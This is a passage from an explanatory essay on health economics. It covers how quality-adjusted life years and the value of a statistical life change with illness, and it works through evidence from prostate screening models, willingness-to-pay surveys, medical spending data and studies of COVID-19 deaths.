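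Rounding probably explains more of these refusals. If the smallest risk on offer is 5%, a person who would accept only 1% has to refuse. Someone who would give up three weeks out of ten years may answer "none". Outside surveys, almost everyone takes small risks to relieve mild conditions, such as the risk of a fatal crash when driving to a pharmacy for hay fever tablets.

Some people who refuse to trade away years of life mean it. In *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods*, participants thought aloud while answering, and nine would not give up any years when a health state seemed good enough. One, a 51-year-old woman, was happy with states that weren't perfect because "I don't think life in general is like that". Participants in the Australian interviews reported in *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing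 health states* wanted time with people they loved, or believed that life has value in itself, although all of them traded years in at least some tasks. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* collects evidence that people who are married, in work or have children tend to trade fewer years. It argues that they hold on to a longer life because of self-esteem and other defences against thoughts of death, but people with families and jobs may simply have more to live for.

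The most plausible reading is that many people would accept a small risk of death for better health, which the survey records as zero, while a minority put length of life first unless a condition is severe. Asking about risks of 10, 100 and 1,000 micromorts as well as 5% would help to distinguish the two groups. If a man accepts 100 micromorts to cure a bad knee but refuses 10,000, the formula can describe his preference with a weight very close to 1.

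An error in a quality weight can be trivial when estimating the loss from a risk of death but serious when estimating the gain from a cure. Suppose someone with 20 years left refuses any risk of death for a cure, so a researcher records a weight of 1 when the true weight is 0.95. The estimated loss from a micromort is then 10.5 minutes instead of 10. But the estimated gain from a cure is zero instead of one QALY, so any treatment for the condition looks worthless and no risk seems justified.

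### Prostate screening

Screening for prostate cancer reverses the trade, since men accept a chance of worse health in return for a lower risk of death. A blood test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein the prostate produces, and men with high levels go on to a scan and perhaps a biopsy. Some of the cancers doctors find this way would never have caused trouble. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and the man may then have treatment that can only harm him. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *Prostate Cancer Screening Economic Model* (2025), 66% of men have moderate or severe erectile dysfunction six months after surgery, and 19% have moderate to severe urinary incontinence. After radiotherapy, the figures are 48% and 6%.

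*Quality-of-Life Effects of Prostate-Specific Antigen Screening* (Heijnsdijk et al., 2012) used a computer simulation to compare these harms with the benefits. The simulation started from 11 years of results from a large European trial, in which screened men were 29% less likely to die of prostate cancer. For every 1,000 men tested each year from age 55 to 69, the model predicted nine fewer deaths from the disease and 73 more years of life, according to the medical news site MDedge. It also predicted 45 overdiagnosed men. Adjusting for quality of life reduced the 73-year gain by 23%, to 56 QALYs. Screening to age 74 would have raised the gain to 82 life-years but left it at 56 QALYs, because the harm to quality of life cancelled the whole benefit of the extra tests.

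The 56 was an average of very uncertain weights. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, screening 1,000 men added 97 QALYs under the most favourable estimates of the side effects and took away 21 under the least favourable. The favourable figure can exceed the 73 years of life gained because screening also spares some men years of advanced cancer.

The latest official British model comes from the University of Sheffield. Rayner, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-effectiveness of Prostate Cancer Screening for Men of Average and High Risk*, simulated a single PSA test at various ages. Men gained years of life whatever age they had the test, but gained QALYs only if they had it before 70, largely because of overdiagnosis. About 28% of the cancers found by screening at 50 were overdiagnosed, compared with half of those at 60 and 82% of those at 70. The share rises because an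 older man is more likely to die of something else before a slow cancer can harm him.

Testing all men once at 60, the best age for a single test, had a net benefit after costs of £11 a man. The model valued a QALY at £20,000, so this equals about five hours of healthy life. When the researchers cut the quality-of-life weights for men with diagnosed cancer by a further 20%, the net benefit became strongly negative.

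So the result depends heavily on weights that are hard to measure well. The Sheffield team derived them by comparing the EQ-5D answers of men 18 months after a diagnosis with those of men of the same age without cancer. The questionnaire doesn't ask about sex or continence, so it records these problems only if they affect something else, such as a man's usual activities or his mood. The UK National Screening Committee concedes that this connection is not always obvious. The weights may therefore understate the harm and make screening look better than it should.

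Critics also questioned the estimates of overdiagnosis. One expert told the Science Media Centre, which gathers experts' views for journalists, that the model fitted British figures for cancer cases and deaths by age badly, and that its overdiagnosis rates weren't credible. The committee had already compared the model with 23 years of results from the European trial and found almost the same reduction in deaths and number of overdiagnosed men. Both may have a point, because a model can get these totals right and still be wrong about the ages at which cancers and deaths occur.

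The Sheffield team then revised the model, with changes including a better MRI scan and new survival data. The UK National Screening Committee's *Screening for prostate cancer* (2026) still concluded that screening all men does more harm than good. The committee recommended a programme only for men with specific gene variants, and the government is paying for three more years of updates to the model, according to *The UK NSC's prostate cancer screening model will remain open* (2026).

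Heijnsdijk's group has also updated its simulation. Yang, van Duuren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of prostate cancer screening protocols*, tested a newer European procedure that uses a risk calculator and an MRI scan to decide who needs a biopsy. They give results in years of life and not in QALYs, but it is easy to work out how bad overdiagnosis would have to be to cancel the benefit. For 10,000 men, the procedure gains 1,281 years of life between the ages of 55 and 69 and overdiagnoses 382 men. Each of those men would have to lose about 3.4 QALYs to wipe out the gain. Continuing to the age of 75 adds only 158 years of life and overdiagnoses another 229 men, so a loss of 0.7 QALYs each would be enough. A fall of 0.07 in a man's weight for ten years would do it. (This is a rough comparison, because it counts the added years as fully healthy and leaves out the men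 whom screening spares from advanced cancer.)

Models of more selective screening disagree even more. *Projected clinical utility of polygenic risk score-stratified cancer screening* (2026), a review of programmes that would use men's genes to decide whom to test, found one set of estimates ranging from a loss of 20,000 QALYs to a gain of 36,000 per 100,000 men.

A health service has to choose one policy for everyone, but a man can decide for himself how much the side effects matter. If he is sure that impotence would trouble him little, his own result is likely to be closer to the favourable end of the 2012 range than the average is. In the United States, official advice since 2018 has left the decision about PSA testing between 55 and 69 to each man and his doctor, and recommended against routine testing from 70. This fits the models fairly well, since before 70 the answer depends on how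 a man sees the side effects, and after 70 testing brings no gain in QALYs on average in the Sheffield model.

### Risks that have nothing to do with the illness

A person with a chronic illness also takes risks that won't make them any healthier, such as going skiing or riding a motorcycle. The benefit is then the same activity that a healthy person would enjoy, and the illness enters the calculation only because it lowers Q, the person's remaining QALYs. If an activity is worth g QALYs, the largest risk it justifies is

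p = g / Q

Suppose a weekend in the mountains is worth one extra day in full health, or 1/365 of a QALY. For a person with 36 QALYs left, this justifies a risk of death of up to 1/(365 × 36), or about 76 micromorts. For a person with 9 QALYs left, it justifies about 304. If value instead scales with years raised to the power of 0.74, the figures fall to 56 and 225.

Poor health is a weaker reason to take more everyday risks than it might seem from the fourfold difference, because most of that difference comes from having fewer years left, which would apply equally to a healthy older person. For someone with 40 years left, a fall in quality weight from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the acceptable risk only by half, to about 114 micromorts.

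Even that increase assumes that the ill person enjoys the weekend as much as a healthy person would. If illness reduces the worth of the weekend by a third, as it does for ordinary days, the weekend is worth two-thirds of a day, and the acceptable risk for the person with 40 years left drops back to 76 micromorts. Illness then has no effect on the acceptable risk, so a person with 15 years left should accept about 203 micromorts whether their weight is 0.6 or 0.9. If the person with 9 QALYs gets only a quarter as much from the weekend as the healthier person does, they should accept no more risk than the healthier person.

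Illness can reduce the value of some activities but not others. Someone with severe lung disease may get little out of a mountain walk, but a daughter's wedding abroad could be worth as much to them as to anyone, or more if they don't expect many more such occasions. The flight may also be more dangerous for them, as an anaesthetic is for a frail patient, and that added danger can use up the extra risk the formula allows. It is therefore unsafe to assume that ill people should generally take more risks, though a person can still apply the formula to each decision with their own estimate of g.

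The same reasoning applies to precautions. Removing one micromort is worth about 19 minutes to the person with 36 QALYs and about 5 to the person with 9. Both should therefore take a precaution that removes one micromort if it takes less than 5 minutes, and neither should if it takes more than 19. They should behave differently only when it takes between 5 and 19 minutes. Fastening a seat belt takes a few seconds, so it is worth doing even for someone with a serious illness. Even within that range, the formula may be a poor guide to what people do. *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay* (2024) warns that models which leave out people's existing illnesses may predict badly how much they invest in their own health, and p × Q accounts for illness only by lowering the value of staying alive.

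## Do people in poor health pay less to avoid a risk of death?

If an hour of healthy life were worth the same amount of money to everyone, a person with 9 remaining QALYs would pay a quarter as much to remove a micromort as a person with 36. But in surveys, people with heart disease, lung disease or cancer offer at least as much as everyone else. Research on what older Americans spend on medical care suggests instead that willingness to pay falls much more steeply with poor health than the QALY method predicts. Payments are hard to interpret partly because they depend on what money is worth to a person as well as what survival is worth, and illness can change both.

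### The value of a statistical life

Economists usually report these payments as the value of a statistical life, or VSL. *Valuation of Health Risks*, an overview of the field, gives the example of a population of 10,000 people, five of whom die of a cancer each year. A screening programme would cut the number to four, though nobody can say in advance whose life it would save. If people would pay an average of $100 each for the programme, together they would pay $1 million to prevent one death, so the VSL is $1 million. The programme reduces each person's risk by 100 micromorts, so a VSL of $1 million equals $1 per micromort.

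The name "value of a statistical life" (VSL) causes a lot of confusion, and some economists want to replace it. Like Howard's price per micromort, a VSL applies only to small risks. It is not based on earnings, although economists once valued a death mainly by the income the person would have earned. That approach was still dominant in 1968, when Thomas Schelling discussed using people's own willingness to pay.

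The formula for the VSL starts from an expected value, as p × Q does, but with money in it. Suppose a woman has a chance s of surviving the year. Life with her present wealth is worth A to her, and dying and leaving the wealth to her heirs is worth D. Her expected value is

s × A + (1 − s) × D

A safety device that raises s by a tiny amount e adds e × (A − D). If she pays x dollars for it, she loses x times the value of a dollar. A dollar is worth a to her if she lives and d if she dies, so its average value is s × a + (1 − s) × d. The most she would pay is the amount at which the gain equals the loss. Dividing that amount by e gives her payment per unit of risk:

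VSL = x / e = (A − D) / (s × a + (1 − s) × d)

The top of the fraction is what she would lose by dying, and the bottom is what a dollar is worth to her on average. For example, if she would lose 100 units of well-being by dying and an extra $1,000 is worth 0.02 units to her, her VSL is (100 / 0.02) × $1,000, or $5 million, so she would pay $5 to remove a micromort.

### What illness does to the fraction

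Suppose the woman becomes ill and life is now worth a third less to her, so the top of the fraction falls from 100 to about 67. If an extra $1,000 is still worth 0.02 units, she would pay $3.33 per micromort instead of $5. But illness may also make money less useful to her. If the value of $1,000 also falls by a third, she would still pay $5. If it falls by half, she would pay $6.67.

We therefore can't tell from economic theory whether poor health lowers the VSL. *Valuation of Health Risks* credits this result to Hammitt (2002) and Strand (2006). The answer depends on how much people benefit from extra money when they are ill, and economists disagree about whether illness raises or lowers that benefit. A man who can no longer travel or eat out has fewer ways to enjoy his savings, but someone who needs a carer and a stairlift may have more use for them.

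A high risk of dying also changes the bottom of the fraction. Someone who will probably die soon has little reason to save money, so they would spend more of it on a slightly better chance of survival. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) called this the dead-anyway effect. Suppose a dollar is worth nothing to the woman once she is dead, so that d is 0. If her chance of surviving the year is 95% instead of 99.9%, she would pay about 5% more per micromort. If it is 50%, she would pay twice as much. The effect is small for most chronic illnesses and large only when death is likely. It disappears if a dollar left to her heirs is worth as much to her as a dollar she spends herself.

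The QALY method ignores the bottom of the fraction. With a single price per QALY, analysts multiply that price by the person's remaining QALYs, so an ill person's survival is always valued below that of a healthy person of the same age. A single price per year of life likewise gives a lower value to the survival of older people. Nielsen, Chilton and McDonald (2026), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements*, calculate that removing 400 micromorts this year adds about 7.5 days to the life expectancy of a 30-year-old in the UK and 2.3 days to that of a 70-year-old. At one price per year, the younger person should pay more than three times as much for this reduction.

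### Surveys in Canada and the United States

Alberini, Cropper and colleagues (2004), in *Does the value of a statistical life vary with age and health status?*, tested these predictions with two surveys of people aged 40 and over. In 1999, 930 residents of Hamilton, Ontario, answered questions on a computer at an office in the city centre. In 2000, 1,200 Americans from a nationally representative panel answered nearly the same questions at home.

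The researchers first taught people about probability with coin tosses, roulette wheels and a grid of 1,000 squares that showed the risk of death in red. They then described a product that would lower the person's chance of dying over the next ten years by 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 1,000, which is about 500 or 100 micromorts a year. Insurance would not cover it, and the person would pay every year for ten years. The researchers asked whether the person would buy it at a randomly chosen price, between $70 and $725 a year in the American survey, then asked about a higher price after a yes or a lower one after a no.

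People with chronic heart disease, lung disease or cancer did not offer to pay less than others to avoid a risk of death. In Canada, none of these illnesses made a detectable difference. In the United States, people with high blood pressure would pay about a third more than others. Americans who had recently been in hospital or an emergency room for a heart or lung problem would pay 63% more, but the Canadian survey found no such effect.

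The samples were large enough to rule out a big fall in what people in poor health would pay. With the two countries combined and age, sex, race, income and education allowed for, the standard errors imply that people with chronic lung disease would pay between 9% less and 51% more than others, and people with heart disease between 17% less and 88% more. Under the QALY method, a fall in the quality weight from 0.9 to 0.6 should reduce the payment by a third, even before counting the years of life lost to the illness.

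The respondents were not very ill, though. The Canadians had to travel to the office, and 455 of the 3,591 eligible households declined because of mobility problems. Many people who have ever been diagnosed with cancer or asthma live almost normally, and the QALY method predicts only a small reduction in what they would pay. So the surveys provide good evidence about people with common chronic illnesses but little about those who are housebound or dying.

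Age had a weak effect. Canadians over 70 would pay about 30% less than younger people. The drop among Americans was about 20% and could easily be due to chance. The difference between the countries is probably not worth explaining, because it reversed when the researchers added the answers about the smaller risk reduction. Americans over 60 then offered less, and Canadians of all ages offered about the same. Americans who expected to live longer didn't offer more money, which is hard to reconcile with any method that values survival by the years it brings.

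### When five times the safety costs the same

The bigger problem with these surveys is how people responded to the size of the risk. Removing 500 micromorts should be worth almost exactly five times as much as removing 100. Some people valued the larger reduction first and others the smaller one, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| Average payment a year (US dollars) | Canada | United States |
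|---|---|---|
| To remove about 500 micromorts a year | $466 | $770 |
| To remove about 100 micromorts a year | $370 | $483 |
| VSL from the larger reduction | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| VSL from the smaller reduction | $3.7 million | $4.8 million |

People would pay 1.3 times as much for the larger reduction in Canada and 1.6 times as much in the United States. The VSL therefore depends more on which risk the researchers asked about than on whether the respondent was ill. (The median payments were closer to the theory, at 1.9 and 3.2 times.)

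Some respondents may have been paying for "more safety", with little attention to the numbers. Between 20% and 25% didn't believe the risk of death they were shown, and about a third doubted that the product would work. If a fivefold difference in risk hardly changed what people offered, it isn't surprising that having fewer or less healthy years didn't either. This weakens the survey as evidence against the QALY method. But far fewer people said yes at higher prices, so they weren't answering at random.

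Among people who told Alberini and colleagues they were confident in their answers, the median payment for the larger reduction was 3.3 times the median for the smaller one in Canada and 8.9 times in the United States. Neither ratio differs significantly from five, the ratio the theory predicts. But the researchers warn that the margins of error are wide, and a ratio of 8.9 is weak support for the theory.

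Cameron and DeShazo ran surveys about specific illnesses, including five cancers, heart disease, strokes, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. Each question described a pattern of years sick, years recovered and years of life lost. *Willingness to pay for health risk reductions* reports large differences in payment between types of illness. If such differences remain between illnesses that take away the same healthy years, a single price per QALY can't describe what people want. According to *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, researchers know little about how changes in people's health, or in the illnesses they expect, affect what they do to reduce their risks. The paper adds that such changes can bias estimates of the VSL.

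### What older Americans spend on their health

Surveys ask about imaginary purchases, so economists prefer to study real ones when they can. The usual evidence comes from the extra wages that workers receive for dangerous jobs, but it covers few people over 65. *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors* (Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha, 2024) uses medical spending. It links a survey of 22,206 Americans aged 67 and over to government records of their illnesses, medical bills and deaths.

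The reasoning is that patients choose how much care to buy. Suppose an extra $10,000 of treatment raises a patient's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000. The treatment costs $10 million per death prevented, of which a patient who pays a quarter of the bill pays $2.5 million. If the patient stops spending at that point, a further small reduction in risk must be worth about $2.5 million per death prevented to them.

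It is hard to work out how many deaths the spending prevents because sick people spend more and die sooner, so in the raw data an extra $1,000 of spending goes with a higher risk of death. To correct for this, the researchers used regional differences in how much treatment doctors provide, which they measured from the bills of 484,000 older people who had moved from one region to another. With this correction, an extra $1,000 lowered the risk of dying in the following year by about 1,890 micromorts on average.

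The resulting VSL is about $930,000 at age 67, $324,000 at 77 and $123,000 at 87. It also rises with health. Among 67-year-olds, it is nearly $2 million for people who call their health excellent and $600,000 for those who call it good. For those in poor health it is about a twentieth of the figure for excellent health. The QALY method would give a gap that large only if people in poor health had a twentieth as many QALYs left as people in excellent health.

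The gap comes mainly from how much risk the money removes. At 77, an extra $1,000 removes about 600 micromorts for people in excellent health and 5,200 for people in poor health. People in poor health can buy safety much more cheaply but don't buy more of it, so Ketcham and colleagues infer that they value it less.

This inference depends heavily on the statistical model, which assumes that $1,000 of spending lowers everyone's risk of dying by about the same proportion. Sick people start with a much higher risk, so in the model the same money is almost certain to remove more micromorts for them. The researchers report that their main results hold under many other specifications, but the estimated effect of spending is only about twice its standard error, and the VSL at 67 could be as high as $5 million.

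Patients may also stop treatment for reasons that have little to do with the value of survival. Another round of chemotherapy takes time and causes pain, in addition to what it costs, and a sick patient may already have had every treatment the doctors think worthwhile. If the total burden on the patient is greater than the bill, the VSL is too low, probably by more for the sick than for the healthy. Ketcham and colleagues found that accounting for who made the decisions and how well people understood their insurance changed the estimates by only about a tenth. They also argue that treatment tends to improve later health, which would make their VSL too high.

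### Spending faster after bad news

Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2025), in *Health risk and the value of life*, argue from how people use their savings that a QALY is worth more money to a sick person. Suppose a woman of 70 has saved enough for 20 more years and then learns that she probably has five. She would now lose fewer years by dying, which lowers her VSL. But she no longer needs to save for her eighties, so she can spend more each year, and an extra dollar is worth less to her. That raises her VSL. Her VSL could go up or down overall, but her VSL divided by her remaining QALYs will usually go up.

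In an earlier version, circulated under the same title, Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif (2023) divided Americans aged 50 and over into 20 states of health, according to how many chronic conditions people had and how many everyday activities, such as dressing or walking, people found difficult. They took each state's death rate, quality weight and medical costs from a simulation built on large national surveys. At 50, life expectancy runs from 30.9 years in the best state to 9.1 in the worst, and the quality weight from 0.88 to 0.54. They then assumed a standard formula for how much people value spending, worked out how a sensible person in each state would use their savings, and calculated what that person would pay to avoid a risk of death.

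In the published version, sick adults would pay nearly twice as much per QALY as healthy ones. The gap was larger in the 2023 figures, where 70-year-olds in the worst health would pay $630,000 per QALY and those in the best health $260,000. But the sickest have about 2.6 QALYs left, after discounting later years, while the healthiest have nearly 11. The sickest would therefore pay less to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, about $1.60 compared with about $2.80 for the healthiest.

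How much people would pay to avoid a risk of death also depends on how long they have been ill. The researchers simulated 22,214 people who were healthy at 50 and followed them to age 80, through about 58,000 health setbacks. Just after a setback, average VSL rose by 3% and average VSL per QALY by 21%. People who had been ill for years would pay less because they had already spent much of their money.

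These figures are calculations of what people would pay if they behaved as the model assumes, not observations of what they paid. The model also leaves out annuities, which pay a fixed income for life. Bauer and colleagues prove that if someone has put all their wealth into a fairly priced annuity, bad news about their lifespan lowers their VSL, because they can't spend the money any faster. A state pension is much like an annuity, so bad news should raise VSL less for people who live mostly on a pension than for people with large savings. The model therefore probably overstates the rise for many retired people.

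Quality of life has little effect in this model. The researchers got the same pattern when they gave everyone perfect health and no medical costs but kept the differences in death rates. This is because their formula multiplies the value of spending by the quality weight, so a permanently lower weight reduces the value of staying alive and the value of a dollar in the same proportion. These reductions cancel, so a person with 40 years left at a weight of 0.6 would pay the same per micromort as a person with 40 years left at 0.9, which is 50% more per QALY. If money were just as useful in poor health, the first person would pay a third less per micromort and the same per QALY. The data can't show which assumption is right, because the researchers chose the formula in advance.

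### Payment per micromort and payment per QALY

A sick person can pay more per QALY than a healthy person even while paying less per micromort. Hammitt (2023) points out in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life* that the same payment can be expressed accurately per life, per year of life or per QALY. Problems arise when someone assumes that one of these rates is the same for everybody.

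Suppose the person with 36 QALYs would pay $7.20 to remove a micromort. Removing it gains that person an expected 36 millionths of a QALY, so they would be paying $200,000 per QALY. The person with 9 QALYs might pay any of the following amounts.

| Person | Per micromort | Per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| 36 QALYs left | $7.20 | $200,000 |
| 9 QALYs left, same price per QALY | $1.80 | $200,000 |
| 9 QALYs left, double the price per QALY | $3.60 | $400,000 |
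| 9 QALYs left, same payment per micromort | $7.20 | $800,000 |
| 9 QALYs left, a twentieth per micromort | $0.36 | $40,000 |

The second row follows the QALY method. Bauer and colleagues' model gives roughly the third row, in which the ill person pays half as much for the same reduction in risk but twice as much per QALY. The survey results from Alberini and colleagues are closest to the fourth, although few of their respondents can have lost three-quarters of their QALYs. The last row uses the gap between excellent and poor health in the study of medical spending.

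In both the model and the surveys, a sick person pays more per QALY, though the size of the difference varies. The study of medical spending conflicts with both, because if people in poor health at 67 really pay a twentieth as much per micromort, they pay less per QALY too. The surveys used a painless imaginary product and got payments that barely reflected the size of the risk. The spending study used real choices, but its result for sick people depends on the assumption about what their spending buys. On balance, the evidence seems fairly good that a moderate chronic illness doesn't reduce what people would pay by as much as the QALY method implies. There is little evidence about severe illness.

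A higher payment per QALY doesn't show that a year is better for a sick person than for a healthy one. In Bauer and colleagues' model, sick people pay more because an extra dollar has become less useful to them. A rich person also pays more than a poor one for the same safety, and few people would conclude that the rich person's year is worth more. Bauer and colleagues advise caution about using such payments to compare the welfare of people in different health. But the payments are a good guide to what each person should buy. A dying man who spends a large share of his savings on a small chance of living longer may be using his money well.

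### Small illnesses and large ones

Payments to avoid nonfatal illnesses also don't rise in proportion to QALYs. In *Valuing nonfatal health risk as a function of illness severity and duration*, Hammitt and Haninger surveyed a representative panel of American adults and described each illness with the EQ-5D. People paid in proportion to the reduction in the chance of illness, so the failure to do so in the Canadian and American surveys is not inevitable. But payments rose much less than proportionately with the illness's severity and duration.

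Haninger and Hammitt (2011), in *Updating the Benefits of Preventing Acute Illness*, report that Americans would pay about $4,500 in total to prevent one mild case of food poisoning lasting a day, and about $6,500 to prevent one severe case lasting a week. If the mild case lowers the quality weight by 0.1 and the severe one by 0.5, the QALY loss from the severe case is 35 times as large, but people would pay only 44% more to prevent it. Under these assumptions, they would pay about $16 million per QALY for the mild case and $680,000 per QALY for the severe one.

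If fatal risks followed the same pattern, payments would resemble those in Bauer and colleagues' model. If payments rose with the square root of the QALYs at stake, the person with 9 QALYs would pay half as much per micromort as the person with 36, and twice as much per QALY. But a day of food poisoning is a poor basis for a rule about losing decades of life. Part of the $4,500 may be for avoiding any illness at all, and part may reflect the same inattention to size that Alberini and colleagues found.

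Nielsen and colleagues suggest getting consistent answers by asking each person a linked set of questions about one illness. Suppose an illness would last a year at a quality weight of 0.8, and a man with 40 years left would pay $5,000 for an immediate cure. The researchers would then ask what risk of death he would accept for the same cure. If he values all years equally, the answer should be 0.2/40, or 5,000 micromorts. He has put the same value on $5,000, on 5,000 micromorts and on 0.2 years of healthy life, so his VSL is $1 million and his value for a year of life is $25,000. The two figures can't conflict, because they come from the same judgement. But the method relies on the standard gamble, and many people refuse to risk death to relieve a mild condition, so anyone who refused here would have an infinite VSL.

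## How much healthy life is lost when a hazard kills mainly people who are already ill?

A government deciding how much to spend on cleaner air or on slowing an epidemic has to estimate how many people would die and, unless it counts only lives, how long and how well they would otherwise have lived. The second estimate is hard for air pollution, heatwaves and flu, which mostly kill people who were already in poor health.

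Analysts usually start from an ordinary life table. In 2019, a man of 80 in England could expect to live another 8.2 years, so the Health Foundation's *1.5 million potential years of life lost to COVID-19* counts 8.2 years for every man of that age who died of the disease. But that figure is an average over fit men and men in nursing homes, and the virus was much more likely to kill those in nursing homes.

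Suppose half the 70-year-olds in a town are healthy and can expect to live 20 more years, while the other half are frail and can expect 6. The life table gives 13 years for everyone. If a virus kills nine frail people for every healthy one, its victims would otherwise have lived another 7.4 years on average, so the life table overstates the loss by about three-quarters.

### Raising the death rate and lowering the weight

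Early in the pandemic, the health economist Andrew Briggs set out a way to correct for existing illness when estimating the QALYs lost to a death. *Using life table methods to calculate QALY losses from deaths* (Briggs, 2020) starts with the standardised mortality ratio, which compares the death rate of people with an illness to the normal rate for their age. A ratio of 2 means they die at twice the normal rate.

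Briggs multiplies the instantaneous death rate by the ratio, because multiplying each year's chance of death can give impossible results for the very old. For example, three times a 40% chance is 120%. His method is the same as raising the chance of surviving the year to the power of the ratio, so a 60% chance of survival becomes 0.6³, or about 22%. He then multiplies each remaining year by the average quality weight at that age and by a further factor for the illness. Finally, analysts can choose to discount later years.

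Death rates in old age double about every seven years, so if illness doubles the death rate of the man of 80, his life expectancy is roughly that of an average man of 87, about five years. *Cost-effectiveness of a whole-area testing pilot of asymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* gives an average quality weight of 0.726 for British people aged 75 and over. If his illness lowers that by a tenth, his weight is 0.65. Accounting for the illness reduces the loss from his death from 8.2 years to about 5, and weighting those years for quality reduces it to about 3.3 QALYs.

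Briggs, Goldstein and colleagues applied the method to Canada, Israel, Norway, the UK and the US in *Estimating (quality-adjusted) life-year losses associated with deaths*. Their US estimate was between 6.1 and 10.2 QALYs per death, according to *The benefits of coronavirus suppression*. That study, a cost-benefit analysis of the US response, used 13.8 life-years, taken from an ordinary life table.

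The Healthcare Economist blog post *Impact of COVID-19 on quality-adjusted life-year lost* (2021) questions using one mortality ratio for all ages. The doubt is reasonable because, in Welsh health records, long-term conditions raised the death rate by a smaller proportion in older people than in younger ones. A ratio that fits people of 60 would therefore underestimate the life expectancy of people of 85.

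### COVID-19 deaths before and after the correction

Hanlon, Chadwick and colleagues began work on *COVID-19* (2021) in March 2020, when some commentators were suggesting that most victims had only a year or two left to live. They combined the ages and illnesses of people who had died in Italy with the records of about 850,000 people in Wales to estimate how long patients with the same conditions would normally live. The estimates allowed for 11 conditions, including heart failure, dementia and cancer. Men over 80 had an average of 7.3 years left if they had none of these conditions and 2 years if they had eight. In Hungary, Ferenci's *Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19* (2021) made a similar adjustment for existing illness, using individual records of 27,837 deaths.

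Milkovska, Wouterse and colleagues (2025) had much more detailed data for *Quantifying the Health Burden of COVID-19 Using Individual Estimates*. They used records of medicines, hospital stays and nursing-home care for everyone in the Netherlands aged 50 or over to find what predicted death between 2012 and 2018. They then estimated how long each of the 39,263 people who died of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 would otherwise have lived. An earlier Dutch study with some of the same researchers, *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years Lost Due to COVID-19 Mortality* (Wouterse, Ram and van Baal), used deaths in nursing homes and estimates of underlying disease to calculate QALYs.

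Reif, Heun-Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the COVID-19 Mortality Burden in the United States*, simulated the future health of a representative sample of US adults and assigned deaths among them in three ways: at random among people of the same age, sex and ethnic group; more often to those with known risk factors such as dementia and obesity; or only to the frailest. The researchers preferred the version with risk factors.

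| Study | Deaths | Loss per death, ignoring illness | Loss per death, allowing for illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanlon and colleagues | Italy, early 2020 | 14 years (men), 12 (women) | 11.6 years (men), 9.4 (women) |
| Ferenci | Hungary, to May 2021 | 10.5 years | 9.2 years |
| Milkovska and colleagues | Netherlands, 2020–21 | 9.0 years | 6.5 years |
| Reif and colleagues | US, to March 2021 | 14.3 years, or 10.8 QALYs | 12.3 years, or 8.9 QALYs |
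| Wouterse and colleagues | Netherlands, 2020 | about 7 QALYs | 3.9 QALYs (men), 3.5 (women) |

The corrections are larger in the two Dutch studies, which measured how much care people needed, than in the Italian and Hungarian ones, which counted diagnoses. We would expect this if a diagnosis is a poor measure of how ill someone is. Hanlon and colleagues had no information on the severity of each condition and did not analyse people in care homes separately, so they accept that their correction may be too small.

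The American figures are high for other reasons too. Reif and colleagues counted all 740,247 excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier years), and about a quarter of them were of people under 65. Their estimate of 8.9 QALYs lost per death would have been 3.1 if the pandemic had killed only the frailest people in each group.

Hughes, Barnard and colleagues (2026), in *Life lost due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated a median loss of 4.8 years for women and 4.4 for men aged 65 and over in England, and contrasted these figures with the 9 to 11.5 years in earlier English studies based on life tables. The contrast exaggerates the effect of frailty, because the earlier figures are averages and include younger victims. The median is also little affected by the few people who lost many years. The middle half of the estimates for women ranged from 1.5 to 16 years.

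In each of these studies, the virus killed some people who were not about to die. In the English study, about 24% of the victims aged 65 and over would have died within a year, but 28% would have lived for at least five years. In the Netherlands, one victim in five had a longer life expectancy than the average for their age, and in the American simulation more than one in three did.

The estimates may still be somewhat too high. Milkovska and colleagues had no data on smoking or obesity, and they predicted each person's lifespan from their health at the start of 2020, so they didn't account for serious illness that began later. Hughes and colleagues simulated everyone over 65 who tested positive, then applied the results by age and sex to the people who died. Those people were probably frailer than the ones who recovered.

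Even a perfect estimate of the years lost per death can be misread. According to Ferenci, a life table for a developed country just before the pandemic implies 11.1 years lost for an ordinary death. The figure is this high because even a person who dies at 80 is counted as losing the further years expected at that age, whatever the cause of death. So a loss of 10 years per death, though it sounds enormous, is about what one would record in a normal year. The figures are more useful for comparing hazards than on their own.

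### A thousand deaths, counted four ways

Suppose a hazard kills 1,000 people aged 60 who would each otherwise have lived another 15 years at a quality weight of 0.6, or 9 QALYs. Another hazard kills 500 healthy people of the same age who would each have lived another 25 years at a weight of 0.9, or 22.5 QALYs. The last column of the table shows how many deaths of healthy people would count as much as the first hazard's 1,000 deaths.

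| What is counted | 1,000 ill people | 500 healthy people | Healthy deaths equal to 1,000 ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Life-years | 15,000 | 12,500 | 600 |
| QALYs | 9,000 | 11,250 | 400 |
| DALYs, as in burden studies | 28,000 | 14,000 | 1,000 |

The hazard that kills ill people is worse by every measure except QALYs. If it had killed 1,000 ill people and the other hazard had killed 700 healthy people, the other hazard would have been worse by life-years too. If the other hazard had killed only 300 healthy people, the hazard to ill people would have been worse by all four measures. The choice of measure therefore affects the ranking only within a certain range of death tolls, and it is worth working out that range before arguing about the measure.

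The DALY total is high because burden studies count 28 years lost for any death at 60. Ranking by lives and ranking by DALYs give the same result here only because all the victims are 60. If the healthy victims were 45 and each had 36 QALYs left, the deaths of 1,000 ill 60-year-olds would equal about 670 healthy victims' deaths in DALYs, 375 in life-years and 250 in QALYs.

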